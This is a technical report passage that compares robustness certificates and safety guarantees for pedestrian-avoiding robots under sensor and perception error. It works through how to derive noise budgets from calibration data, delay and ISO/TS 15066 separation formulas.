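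Raising σ to 1 increases r to 0.21 but makes the policy unsafe. With a pedestrian standing in the robot's path, the average for driving straight on is 0.36, still above 0.35, so the robot drives at the pedestrian. Wu and colleagues describe a milder form of this trade-off, in which more smoothing steadies the Q-values but narrows the gap between the best two actions. Their agents tolerated a σ of up to 1.0 in the video game Freeway, while in Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most of them.

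A more basic problem for collision avoidance is that the right action may change when a pedestrian is 30 cm closer than estimated. If it does, a certificate that the robot would act the same at both distances guarantees that it would act wrongly at one of them.

### The reward of a whole trip

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of an entire episode instead. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation. If it then succeeds with probability p when nobody tampers with its sensors, its probability of success under attack is at least

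Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B limits the square root of the sum of the squared errors over the whole episode. "Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching the goal without a collision. Unlike CARRL's certificate, this bound applies to the reward the agent actually collects. Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 episodes. A robot developer would have to run that many trips in a simulator, so the guarantee would cover only the simulator's pedestrians.

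Suppose a robot succeeds on 95% of trips with σ = 0.2 m. For B = 0.2 m, the guaranteed success rate is 74%. But a ten-second trip with ten decisions a second contains 100 observations, and a constant error of ε adds up to ε√100, or 10ε, so B = 0.2 m covers a constant error of only 2 cm. A constant error of 10 cm needs B = 1 m, which lowers the guaranteed success rate to 0.04%. Setting σ to 1 m would restore the 74%, but only if the robot still succeeded on 95% of trips with that much noise added to every observation.

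An error budget shared across the steps of a trip suits an attacker who strikes rarely. It covers a single 20 cm error at the worst possible moment, which exceeds a CARRL limit of 10 cm per step. Ordinary sensor error, whether from a misaligned lidar or random noise, is always present, so it uses up a shared budget as the trip goes on. CARRL's per-step limit does not run out, but CARRL does not provide a guarantee for the trip as a whole.

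The experiments fit this. In a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the certified reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack, but in full games it was not. Kumar and colleagues also constructed an environment in which the bound is exact, so improving it requires assumptions about the environment.

CROP offers two reward certificates of its own. The first converts a per-step limit ε into ε√H over H steps, with the same result for long trips. The second avoids the √H factor by following every action that an error within the limit could trigger at each step and reporting the lowest total reward found. This search requires a deterministic environment, so it can't be used for most encounters with people.

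A further difficulty is that an average reward can hide a collision risk, as the previous section's example of a trip with a 52% chance of collision showed. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises risk:

U = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

R is the total reward and β is negative. When β is close to zero, U is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times the variance of the reward. With β = −1, a trip certain to earn 0.35 scores 0.35, while the trip with the 52% collision risk has the same average reward but scores 0.17.

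The method replaces the possible effects of an attack with a larger set of probability distributions that is easier to search, then finds the worst case in that set by solving a two-variable optimisation problem. In tests on a simulated moon lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine-maintenance problem, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially for large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered the bounds. In the maintenance problem, the cautious policy repaired the machine early, so a small misreading of its wear changed the decision less often. A robot that gives way early might benefit similarly, but the experiments didn't include one.

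The budget is again a total for the episode, and the derivation assumes that only the first observation is wrong. Kumar and colleagues proved, for their own bound, that putting the whole budget into the first observation is the worst case, so the assumption may be justifiable. As written, the derivation does not cover a sensor that is wrong at every step.

### Training against bounded observation error

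Another approach is to train the policy to handle wrong observations. The usual model is the state-adversarial decision process, which adds an opponent to reinforcement learning. At each step the true state is s, and the opponent picks an observation from a set B(s) around it. The policy acts on that observation, but the next state depends on the action and the true state s. A policy's value is the reward it collects against the worst opponent. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines B(s) as all observations within a distance ε of the true state, and defines the robustness gap as the value lost to the opponent. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same model.

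B(s) is a noise budget that renews at every step, like CARRL's. But CARRL calculates an action's value as if all later observations will be perfect, while here the opponent corrupts those too.

Huan Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2020, showed that there may be no single policy that does best against the worst opponent in every state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, proved that such a policy exists under their consistency assumption, which states that errors within the budget never change which action is best. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the most robust one, so robustness requires no loss of ordinary performance. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), restates the assumption as a restriction on the opponent,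 who may choose only observations that share the true state's best action.

Both papers argue that exceptions are rare. An exception can occur only within ε of a state where two actions tie or the best achievable Q-values jump. The papers estimate the volume of these exceptions at around εᵈ for d inputs, which is tiny when d is large.

If Q-values change continuously, any path from a state where driving straight on is best to one where turning is best must pass through a tie. Ties in collision avoidance therefore form a boundary, and the estimate above, which would fit isolated ties, does not apply. The volume of a strip around a boundary is proportional to ε, however many inputs there are. In the two-input example, the boundary is x + v = 0.35. With a budget of 0.3 m and 0.1 m/s, and a pedestrian moving at 0.2 m/s, every offset from −0.25 m to 0.55 m is an exception, which makes a strip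 80 cm wide across the robot's path.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from video games, where the observation is an image. A slight change in pixel brightness doesn't change where a ball appears in the image, but a 30 cm error in an observation vector describes a different situation that could easily be real. The robot in the example observes (0.5, 0.2) in two cases: when the truth is (0.2, 0.1) and it should turn, and when the truth is (0.8, 0.3) and it should drive on. No policy can be right in both cases, so robustness requires giving up some performance on close passes.

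The papers' second result depends less on the assumption. The Bellman error is the difference between a predicted Q-value and the sum of the reward that follows and the discounted prediction for the next state. Ordinary training reduces the average of this error. Li, Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem in which a Q-function can be very close to correct on average and give good actions in nearly every state, yet almost every state has a nearby observation that triggers a wrong action. If the Q-function's largest error is small instead, only a band about 2ε wide remains vulnerable. They therefore trained a network to minimize an approximation of the largest Bellman error, and it scored almost the same with and without attacks on four Atari games.

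CARRL's guarantee about true values assumes that every predicted value is within α of the correct value. If the largest Bellman error is e, α can be as large as e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, even an e of 0.01 allows an α of 0.33, which is almost the whole value of turning in the example. Training also samples only some states, so the largest Bellman error is never known exactly.

In practice, robust training has substantially reduced performance when there is no attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared it with ordinary training on four simulated walking and running tasks, and found that it cut the reward by 32% to 72%. Under the worst attack, robust training did far better. On the task with the 72% loss, the robust policy earned 1,079 and the ordinary one −213. The researchers attribute the loss to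 the training process, because strong opponents create many mediocre policies that small adjustments cannot improve. Around pedestrians, some of the loss would probably remain even with perfect training.

*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) estimates how much error a finished policy can tolerate, instead of starting from a given error. The user sets an acceptable loss of reward, and the program computes a separate limit for each input in each state, with tighter limits where the policy is more sensitive. In a preliminary test on a hopping robot, a constant error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the total reward from 3,548 to 415, while the same error in the torso's angle had no noticeable effect. The program uses approximations to compute the limits, so they are useful for testing but do not certify anything. The sensor's actual error may also be larger or smaller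 than these limits.

### Tubes through space and time

A planner can avoid Q-values by checking whether the robot and a pedestrian could be in the same place at the same time. *ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026) treats time as a third dimension, so a moving body traces a tube, and two bodies collide only if their tubes intersect. The program widens the other body's tube to include every position it might occupy, and adds a safety margin to the robot's tube.

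One version, ColNav-R, takes fixed limits on position, speed and heading. After t seconds, the half-widths of the uncertain region are

along the direction of travel: p + δs·t + s·t·(1 − cos δψ)

across it: p + (s + δs)·t·sin δψ

where p is the position limit, s the estimated speed, and δs and δψ the limits on speed and heading error. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s with limits of 0.3 m, 0.2 m/s and 10 degrees, the region starts as a square 0.6 m on a side. Three seconds later it is 1.9 m long and 2.3 m wide, before adding the pedestrian's body. Velocity error causes most of this growth.

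The other version, ColNav-C, uses a Kalman filter's uncertainty estimate and allows for random changes in speed and direction. Its region is an ellipse that extends k standard deviations from the predicted position. With k = 2, a two-dimensional Gaussian ellipse contains the true position about 86% of the time, compared with 95% in one dimension. That probability applies to each moment separately, not to the whole three seconds.

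The program stores each tube as a tree of nested boxes, so it can quickly discard parts that are far apart. Checking 35 candidate paths against five moving bodies took 22 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

Sudha and colleagues tested the planner in a simulator for small self-driving cars. In the scenario behind their headline result, two other bodies drove along curves, but the planner predicted straight paths. Each method had 20 trials, and success meant reaching the goal without a collision. With lidar noise of 2 cm, ColNav-C succeeded in 100% of trials and the best competing method in 65%. ColNav-R succeeded in 55%, because its tube contains only straight paths and a turning body can leave it. With 10 cm of noise, the success rates were 70% for ColNav-C, 60% for ColNav-R and 30% for the best competing method.

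So the 100% success rate applies to only one version at one noise level. Even if the true failure rate were 14%, twenty trials in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty. ColNav-C was also more cautious, and at k = 2 it raised up to five times as many false alarms as ColNav-R. None of the moving bodies was a pedestrian, and people can stop or turn more sharply than a small car.

### A limit on the probability of getting too close

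A chance constraint lets the robot take a small, stated risk. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *U-OBCA*, require that

P(distance ≥ d_min) ≥ 1 − α

for every obstacle at every time step of the planned path. In this formula α is the accepted risk. The budget is the covariance of the errors, which describes how large they typically are and how they vary together. If the error towards the robot is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15 cm, an α of 5% requires a margin of 25 cm and an α of 0.1% requires 46 cm.

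U-OBCA allows the error distribution to differ from a Gaussian. The engineer sets a limit on how much it may differ, and the planner guards against every distribution within that limit. A larger limit is more likely to include the true distribution but makes the robot more cautious. The method recovers some space by using the actual outlines of vehicles and obstacles instead of circles around them, which helps in places like car parks.

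The risk limit α applies to one obstacle at one moment, so five pedestrians over 30 time steps give 150 constraints. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the robot would keep its distance throughout only 22% of the time. Real errors persist from step to step, so failures tend to occur together and the actual probability should be higher. To guarantee 99% for the whole path without assuming that failures occur together, α would have to be about 0.007%.

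The method also requires that the errors average to zero and that the engineer know their covariance in advance. A misaligned sensor's errors do not average to zero, and a covariance measured in daylight may be wrong at night. Conformal prediction, which sets limits from past errors, does not need a known covariance.

### Barrier functions with measurement error

ColNav and U-OBCA look a few seconds ahead, whereas a barrier function can keep the robot safe indefinitely by limiting how fast the robot approaches danger. The function is positive in safe states, and the controller must keep its rate of decrease below a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor et al., 2020) extends this method to robots that can only estimate their state from imperfect perception.

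Suppose a robot and a pedestrian move along a line, and the gap between them may shrink by at most 1 m/s for each metre that remains. Without sensor error, a robot that measures a gap of 1 m to someone standing still may drive at up to 1 m/s. With an error budget of 0.3 m for the gap and 0.2 m/s for the pedestrian's velocity, the gap might be only 0.7 m and the pedestrian might be approaching at 0.2 m/s, so the robot must keep to 0.5 m/s. If it can adjust its speed instantly and always obeys this rule, the gap never closes.

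The guarantee fails if no available action satisfies the rule, for instance when someone runs at a robot that cannot reverse fast enough. Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway. They also used it to work out how much perception error a controller can tolerate.

### Comparing the guarantees

The geometric methods come closest to what a pedestrian needs because their guarantees concern distance rather than predicted reward. But they need an explicit model of how people move, whereas CARRL's network learns this in training. Neither CARRL nor the other methods cover missed detections.

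| Method | What it guarantees | Form of the budget | Model it needs | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL | Minimum predicted Q-value for an action | Limit for each input at every step | The network's weights | Error above the limit; for true values, also wrong predictions |
| CROP (action) | Same action despite the error | Length of the error at one step | Range of the Q-values | Error longer than r |
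| Policy smoothing, risk-sensitive bounds | Minimum success rate or risk-adjusted reward for a trip | One total for the whole trip | A simulator or many repeated trips | Persistent error that exceeds the total; people unlike those in the trial trips |
| State-adversarial training | Ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust | Set of possible observations at every step | Exact optimal values | Errors that change the best action; imperfect training |
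| ColNav-R | No collision within the planning horizon | Limits on position, speed and heading | Constant velocity | Turning, stopping or speeding up |
| ColNav-C | Other body inside its region with a stated probability at each moment | Covariance and a number of standard deviations | Kalman filter with random changes of motion | Wrong covariance; sharper manoeuvres than the filter allows for |
| U-OBCA | Minimum distance with a stated probability, per obstacle and time step | Covariance and distance from a Gaussian | Vehicle motion and predicted obstacle paths | Biased errors; wrong covariance |
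| Measurement-robust barrier functions | Robot stays within a safe set | Limit on the error in the estimated state | Motion of the robot and the pedestrian | Error above the limit; no action that satisfies the rule |

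## Setting the budget from measured sensor error

A certified bound protects a pedestrian only if the true state lies within the noise budget, so each limit in the budget needs evidence about the relevant sensors. An engineer can take the limit from a datasheet, measure the error by comparing the robot's estimates with the true values, or use the uncertainty that the tracking software reports while the robot drives, but these methods can give very different limits.

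A robot arm's repeatability is how closely it returns to the same point. The arm can return to the same wrong point every time, so repeatability does not measure the error in a computed position. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) compared the position that software computed for a factory arm with the position in the manufacturer's model. The mean differences were 7 to 11 mm along the three axes, although the arm's repeatability was 0.1 mm. Yet a worked example in COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a test protocol for robot arms that keep their distance from workers, uses 0.1 mm as the robot's position uncertainty.

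### Datasheets, calibration and trackers

A datasheet describes the raw measurement under the maker's test conditions. It leaves out any error that the detector and the tracker add afterwards.

Calibration against ground truth covers the whole chain. Someone walks in front of the robot while a more accurate system, such as motion capture, records their true position. Subtracting the true values from the robot's estimates gives a list of errors for each entry in the observation vector, which shows the average offset, the spread and the extreme values. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a measurement whose uncertainty depends on identifiable factors. *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a later set of slides by Czarnecki, suggests recording distance,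 lighting, crowding and how much of the person is hidden. Without such records, the engineer gets one average error that is too large for people nearby and too small for people far away.

The number of samples limits what a calibration can prove. If none of n independent errors exceeds a limit, the true rate of larger errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Bricher and Müller collected 1,000 samples per body part in each three-minute measurement. If every error had stayed within a limit, that would show only that fewer than about 0.3% of errors exceed it. The actual evidence is weaker, because samples taken 0.18 seconds apart are not independent.

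A Kalman filter outputs a covariance with every estimate, so it can supply a new standard deviation for each entry at each step. But the filter computes this covariance from an engineer's choice of noise level and motion model, not from the true error. Suppose the filter assumes independent errors of 5 cm and a stationary person. After 100 readings, its standard deviation for the person's position is 0.5 cm. If a misaligned sensor shifts every reading by 10 cm, the estimate is still 10 cm off, or 20 of the filter's standard deviations. A calibration run can expose this, because each true error divided by the filter's standard deviation should be between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

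### Pedestrian position

A lidar with a range accuracy of 2 cm can misplace a pedestrian's centre by much more than 2 cm. The datasheet figure applies to the distance along one beam to the surface it hits, but the policy uses the position of the body's centre. If we treat the person as a disc of radius 0.3 m and the beams are evenly spaced, the average of the visible points lies 0.24 m in front of the centre. Software can correct this offset for a typical body, but some error remains because people differ in size and shape. A lidar mounted near the ground detects only legs. When someone's feet are 0.6 m apart in mid-stride and one leg hides the other, the visible leg is 0.3 m from the middle of the body.

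Beams also spread out with distance. At a spacing of half a degree, neighbouring beams are 9 cm apart at 10 m, and the edge of the body can be anywhere between them. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* adds two software causes of error, which are misalignment between separate scans and voxelisation, which replaces the points with small cubes. COVR's example allows for an error of 0.1 m in a person's position measured by lidar. That is five times the 2 cm above, but it is a design value for a hypothetical sensor, not a measurement.

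Bricher and Müller measured the error in position estimates from a depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435i, by comparing them with motion capture. One person wearing reflective markers stood, sat and moved in front of the camera, and four neural networks estimated the person's position from its images. Two networks located the body as a whole, with depth errors under 10 cm at distances below 4 m. The other two located individual body parts, with depth errors of up to 15 cm at these distances but sideways errors of about 7 cm for most body parts.

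Accuracy fell quickly with distance. Bricher and Müller judged that beyond 5 m a safety system would have to allow for errors above 0.5 m, mostly in depth. The sideways error increased only slightly. A stereo camera infers depth from the small shift between two images, so its depth error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

The whole-body networks also showed errors of more than 30 cm in one direction across the image. The test probably caused most of this error, because it compared the body point nearest the camera with the nearest marker, which could be on a different part of the body.

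These figures need converting before they go into a budget. Bricher and Müller obtained their "upper" bounds by adding one standard deviation to the mean offset. If the errors are Gaussian, such a bound contains between 68% and 84% of them, depending on the size of the offset relative to the spread. Doubling the bound captures at least 95% of the errors in one coordinate, whatever the offset. The data come from one person and one camera, so a robot developer should treat them as a starting point.

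A detector's benchmark score cannot replace this kind of measurement. Many benchmarks count a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough, which mixes errors in position with errors in size. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends a distance threshold instead, on the grounds that a vehicle can often respond safely despite some position error.

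### Pedestrian velocity

Radar measures velocity directly, but only along its line of sight, so it registers almost nothing when someone crosses at a right angle. When a tracker infers velocity from successive positions instead, the error depends on how many it uses. If it fits a straight line to n positions taken Δt apart, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ, the velocity has a standard deviation of

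σᵥ = (σ/Δt) · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

With σ = 5 cm and readings 0.1 seconds apart, two readings give 0.71 m/s, six give 0.12 m/s and eleven give 0.05 m/s.

The longer fit also lags more. When someone walking at 1.4 m/s stops suddenly, the eleven-reading fit is initially wrong by the full 1.4 m/s, and half a second later it still gives 0.7 m/s. An engineer has to decide whether the limit on velocity error should cover only steady walking or also sudden stops, which would make it many times larger.

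The gap between surface and centre can also make a stationary person appear to move. If the robot drives past a standing person at 1 m/s with 1 m between them, the direction from the person to the robot rotates at about one radian per second at the closest point. An estimated centre that is always 0.24 m too close to the robot then moves at about 0.24 m/s.

In driving simulations with pedestrians, *Modeling Perception Errors* found that the size of the position error had little effect on how close the vehicle came to the person. In one scenario the vehicle failed even with little or no error. Lost tracks mattered more, because as the probability of losing the track approached 0.5, the vehicle could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity and did not brake. A limit on velocity error from a calibration run with unbroken tracks does not apply after a track is lost. Until the tracker has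 collected enough new positions, the limit should be at least a full walking speed.

### Radius and the robot's own state

Software can give every pedestrian the same radius. If actual radii range from 0.2 m to 0.4 m, including coats and bags, a default of 0.3 m with an error limit of 0.1 m covers them. Someone pushing a pram needs a larger default. If the observation vector also contains the sum of the robot's and pedestrian's radii, that entry needs the same limit.

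The error limit can be zero for the robot's own radius and preferred speed. Errors in its heading and its distance to the goal depend on how well it knows its location. These errors do not change a pedestrian's recorded position if the robot measures people relative to its own body. But some policies use axes that point towards the goal, so a heading error of 2 degrees shifts a person 4 m away by 14 cm and shifts everyone else in view in the same direction.

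### How much two standard deviations cover

For Gaussian error, Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of two standard deviations, based on the figure in the sensor's datasheet. They say the resulting action accounts for the worst case "with 95% confidence". This is correct for one uncertain input at one moment, but their pedestrian simulations had two.

All the inputs have to be within their limits for the certificate to hold. A Gaussian error stays within two standard deviations with probability 0.954, so two independent errors both do so with probability 0.954², or 91%. The coverage of a box-shaped budget keeps falling as inputs are added:

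| Uncertain inputs | Coverage with two standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 91% | 2.2 |
| 4 (position and velocity of one pedestrian) | 83% | 2.5 |
| 20 (position and velocity of five pedestrians) | 39% | 3.0 |

The tracker computes position and velocity from the same measurements, so their errors are not really independent. Limits of 2.5 standard deviations still give at least 95% coverage. Each input has a 1.2% chance of exceeding its limit, so the chance that any of the four does is at most 5%, however the errors are related. An ellipse with the same limits covers less. With four independent inputs, an ellipse of two standard deviations contains the true state only 59% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 3.1 standard deviations.

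Coverage over a whole trip is lower still. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second trip has 100 steps. If the errors at each step were independent, a single input would stay within two standard deviations for the whole trip only about 1% of the time. Raising this to 95% would require a budget of 3.5 standard deviations for one input and 3.8 for four.

An error outside the budget doesn't necessarily cause a collision. The pedestrian may be further away than the robot assumed, or the robot may still choose the right action. The 95% is the chance that the certificate applies, and the chance of a safe encounter can be higher or lower.

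### Offsets, outliers and persistent errors

These calculations assume that the errors average to zero. An average offset of one standard deviation lowers the coverage of a single input from 95% to 84%, and an offset of two standard deviations lowers it to 50%. If calibration shows a stable offset, the engineer should subtract it from the estimates. Otherwise the limit has to grow by the size of the offset.

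Real sensors also produce occasional errors far larger than a Gaussian distribution predicts. A stereo camera sometimes matches the wrong points in its two images, and Bricher and Müller had to discard depth readings close to zero for this reason. Trackers can make large errors when they confuse two people. Suppose 95% of position errors have a standard deviation of 5 cm and the other 5% have one of 50 cm. The overall standard deviation is 12 cm. Twice that covers 97% of the errors, slightly more than the 95% for a Gaussian. But 2.3% of errors exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian, so a larger multiple adds less protection than the table suggests.

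With enough data, the engineer can read each limit from the measured errors. For 95% joint coverage of four inputs, each limit should contain 98.75% of the errors recorded for that input. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation and not the shape of the distribution, a limit of two standard deviations either side of the mean is guaranteed to cover only 75% of the errors. Guaranteeing 95% for one input takes about 4.5 standard deviations.

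Errors also persist from one step to the next. A tracker that places someone 20 cm too far to the left will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. This makes the 1% figure for a whole trip too pessimistic, because the trip does not contain 100 independent chances for an error to exceed the budget. But once an error exceeds the budget, it may stay above it for many decisions in a row, which gives the robot less chance to correct a bad turn.

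### Delay

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.28 m during a 0.2-second delay between measurement and action. If the delay is not corrected, the position in the observation vector is off by that distance, which is almost the whole 0.3 m position limit in the crossing scene at the start of the report.

Bricher and Müller measured the delay of their system by flashing a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most processing steps then had to run twice. A budget should use this longest delay instead of the average. In their system, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could cover almost 1.4 m in that time, far more than the camera's position error at close range.

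Delay shifts the estimate in a predictable direction, so the tracker can correct most of it by moving each person's estimated position forward along their estimated velocity. The remaining error is roughly the velocity error multiplied by the delay. A velocity error of 0.3 m/s and a delay of 0.2 seconds leave an error of 6 cm instead of 28 cm. But if the person stops just after the measurement, the correction puts the estimate 28 cm too far ahead.

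### A budget for a sidewalk robot

The budget below is for a delivery robot driving at 1 m/s along a sidewalk in good light, with one clearly visible pedestrian walking steadily less than 4 m away. The robot takes ten readings a second with a forward-facing depth camera like the one Bricher and Müller tested. The tracker fits velocity to eleven readings and corrects for a 0.2-second delay.

The position limits are the measured bounds of 15 cm in depth and 7 cm sideways, multiplied by 2.5 to give 95% joint coverage for position and velocity if the errors are Gaussian. The velocity limits come from the straight-line formula, treating the same bounds as standard deviations. All limits are rounded up. The other numbers are assumptions that a developer would need to check.

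| Entry | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position, forward | 2.5 × 0.15 m, plus 0.08 m for body size and 0.07 m for delay | 0.53 m |
| Pedestrian's position, sideways | 2.5 × 0.07 m, plus 0.03 m for delay | 0.21 m |
| Pedestrian's velocity, forward | 2.5 × 0.143 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Pedestrian's velocity, sideways | 2.5 × 0.067 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Distance to the pedestrian | Corner of the position box | 0.58 m |
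| Pedestrian's radius; sum of radii | Assumed range of body sizes | 0.1 m |
| Robot's distance to the goal | Assumed location error | 0.1 m |
| Robot's heading | Assumed | 2° |
| Robot's radius and preferred speed | Known | 0 |

The 0.08 m for body size allows for uncertainty in the distance from the body's visible surface to its centre when the radius could be off by 0.1 m. Without the correction for delay, the position limits would be 0.74 m forward and 0.46 m sideways, which is more than double the sideways limit with the correction.

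The velocity limits are the least certain of the calculated values. They assume that position errors are independent from one reading to the next, so an error that drifts over a second could cause a larger velocity error. They also exclude sudden stops, starts and turns.

The forward limit is large compared with the budgets that worked well in simulation, where reward dropped once the limit exceeded about 0.2 m. A developer could reduce the limit by measuring and subtracting the camera's offset, or by adding a lidar to improve the depth estimate. Lowering the limit without better evidence would make the robot less hesitant, but the certificate would apply less often.

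The 4 m range also leaves little time to react, because a robot driving at 1 m/s and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s cover that distance in 1.7 seconds. To react sooner, the robot must use estimates from beyond 5 m, where an error bound of 0.5 m becomes a forward limit of at least 1.25 m.

### The separation-distance formula

Factory safety engineers already use explicit allowances for position error. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for the smallest distance a robot may keep from a person before it has to slow down or stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as

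Sₚ = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows what each term contributes in COVR's example of a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.4 seconds to detect the person, and the robot takes 0.512 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.46 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.40 m |
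| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.26 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the monitored area before detection | 0.30 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.0001 m |

The total distance is 2.515 m. Position uncertainty accounts for only 4% of it, while the person's movement accounts for more than half. Halving the detection time would shorten the distance by 0.52 m, far more than a perfect position sensor would.

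The formula has no term for velocity error. It does not need one when the system does not measure a person's speed, because the formula then assumes the person approaches the robot at 1.6 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 also allows a calculation from measured speeds. In COVR's slower example, the person approaches at 0.4 m/s, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s and the required distance is 0.896 m. But if the measured speed could be 0.36 m/s too low, as in the sidewalk budget, the person could come another 0.33 m closer before the robot stopped. An engineer who uses measured speeds should add this margin to the required distance.

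Himmelsbach and colleagues also give no coverage in their definition of Z_d, which refers only to the sensing system's "measurement tolerance". One engineer could therefore enter one standard deviation and another could enter three for the same sensor. COVR's protocol requires anyone who has to estimate or round a value to do so in the direction that increases the distance.

The International Organization for Standardization has since incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066 into a full standard, ISO 10218-2. The 2025 edition places the separation distance in a normative annex, which contains requirements and not just advice (ISO, 2025). The standard covers industrial workplaces and excludes service robots that the public can approach, as well as the hazards of a robot arm's movement on a mobile platform. A sidewalk robot's developer can still use the formula, but following it does not show that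 the robot meets a standard for public spaces.

The formula would also be impractical on a sidewalk, because a robot that stopped whenever someone came within 2.5 m would stop for almost everyone it met. CARRL uses position error to choose between turns, so the robot can keep moving past people, but its certificate does not guarantee a distance from them.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with uncertain perception

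Self-driving cars have a comparable set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum following distance is the distance the rear car covers while reacting and braking, minus the distance the front car covers while braking. If every road user obeys the rules, no collision occurs. The calculation assumes the car knows the positions and speeds of the others exactly.

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends RSS to uncertain perception. According to Czarnecki's slides, the car replaces each measured number with an interval and each uncertain classification with a broader category, so "pedestrian, standing" might become "pedestrian, standing or walking". An action is safe only if the RSS rules allow it in every situation that fits these intervals and categories. If a person might be anywhere between 9.5 m and 10.5 m away, the car must be able to stop within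 9.5 m.

This use of intervals closely resembles a noise budget. The main difference is that PURSS divides actions into safe and unsafe ones, whereas CARRL ranks all of them by their lowest predicted reward and may choose one that risks a collision. PURSS needs explicit rules for what counts as safe, and these rules depend on assumptions about how other people will move.

PURSS also gives a way to decide which perception errors matter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that it compares the actions allowed in the perceived situation with those allowed in the true one, and that an error is a potential safety risk if it makes a forbidden action look permissible. A 20 cm error that leaves the set of safe actions unchanged is harmless by this measure, even if it would count as large in a calibration report. Salay and colleagues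 later developed a measure of how severe the resulting harm could be, but their case study covered misclassifications, not position errors.

The slides give example requirements for a car with something ahead in its lane. To decide whether the lane is blocked, the car must know the distance to within 5 cm, with an accepted error probability of 10⁻⁹. To follow a moving vehicle instead of stopping, it must know the distance to within 25 cm and the velocity to within 0.5 m/s, with an error probability of 10⁻⁴. The car can tolerate the higher probability because it can stop when it is unsure.

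Allowing distance errors above 25 cm at a rate of at most 10⁻⁴, or above 5 cm at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹, is far stricter than a 95% budget. If the errors were Gaussian, the first limit would require a standard deviation of about 6 cm and the second about 8 mm. To confirm the 10⁻⁹ rate by testing alone, an engineer would need about three billion independent samples with no error above 5 cm. Czarnecki concluded that developers could not yet assure machine-learned perception to the level that collision avoidance requires, and suggested using it to reduce risks further ahead.

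One way to relax the worst case is to accept a stated risk. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) caps the probability that the car keeps less than the safety distance required with perfect perception. The result is only as reliable as the error distribution it is based on.

The limits can also vary with conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a following distance long enough for an icy hill would make a car far too cautious on flat, dry road. It proposes dividing the operating conditions into small regions and proving safety separately within the limits of each. The car can then keep a shorter distance on the dry road, as long as it correctly recognises which region it is in.

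## Adapting the budget to blind spots, poor light and changing noise

The sidewalk budget in the previous section applies to one clearly visible pedestrian in good light. At dusk the position errors may be larger, and someone behind a parked van may be missing from the observation vector. An engineer can change the budget as conditions change, instead of using a budget large enough for the worst conditions all day, which would make the robot needlessly hesitant at noon.

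Lütjens and colleagues note in a single sentence that ε can follow sensor noise that varies over time. Everett and colleagues add that it could adapt to a perturbation whose size is unknown beforehand. In both papers ε stayed fixed during each run, so the idea was not tested. The 2019 paper does not discuss lighting or blind spots. The abstract of Everett's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for robust autonomous navigation in human environments* (2020), describes the framework as robust to uncertainty in the observations but does not mention them either.

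The budget ε is easy to change in CARRL because it is not an input to the network. The robot uses it only to calculate the bounds, which it does at every step anyway, so changing it requires no retraining or extra computing time. Each step's guarantee depends only on that step's budget.

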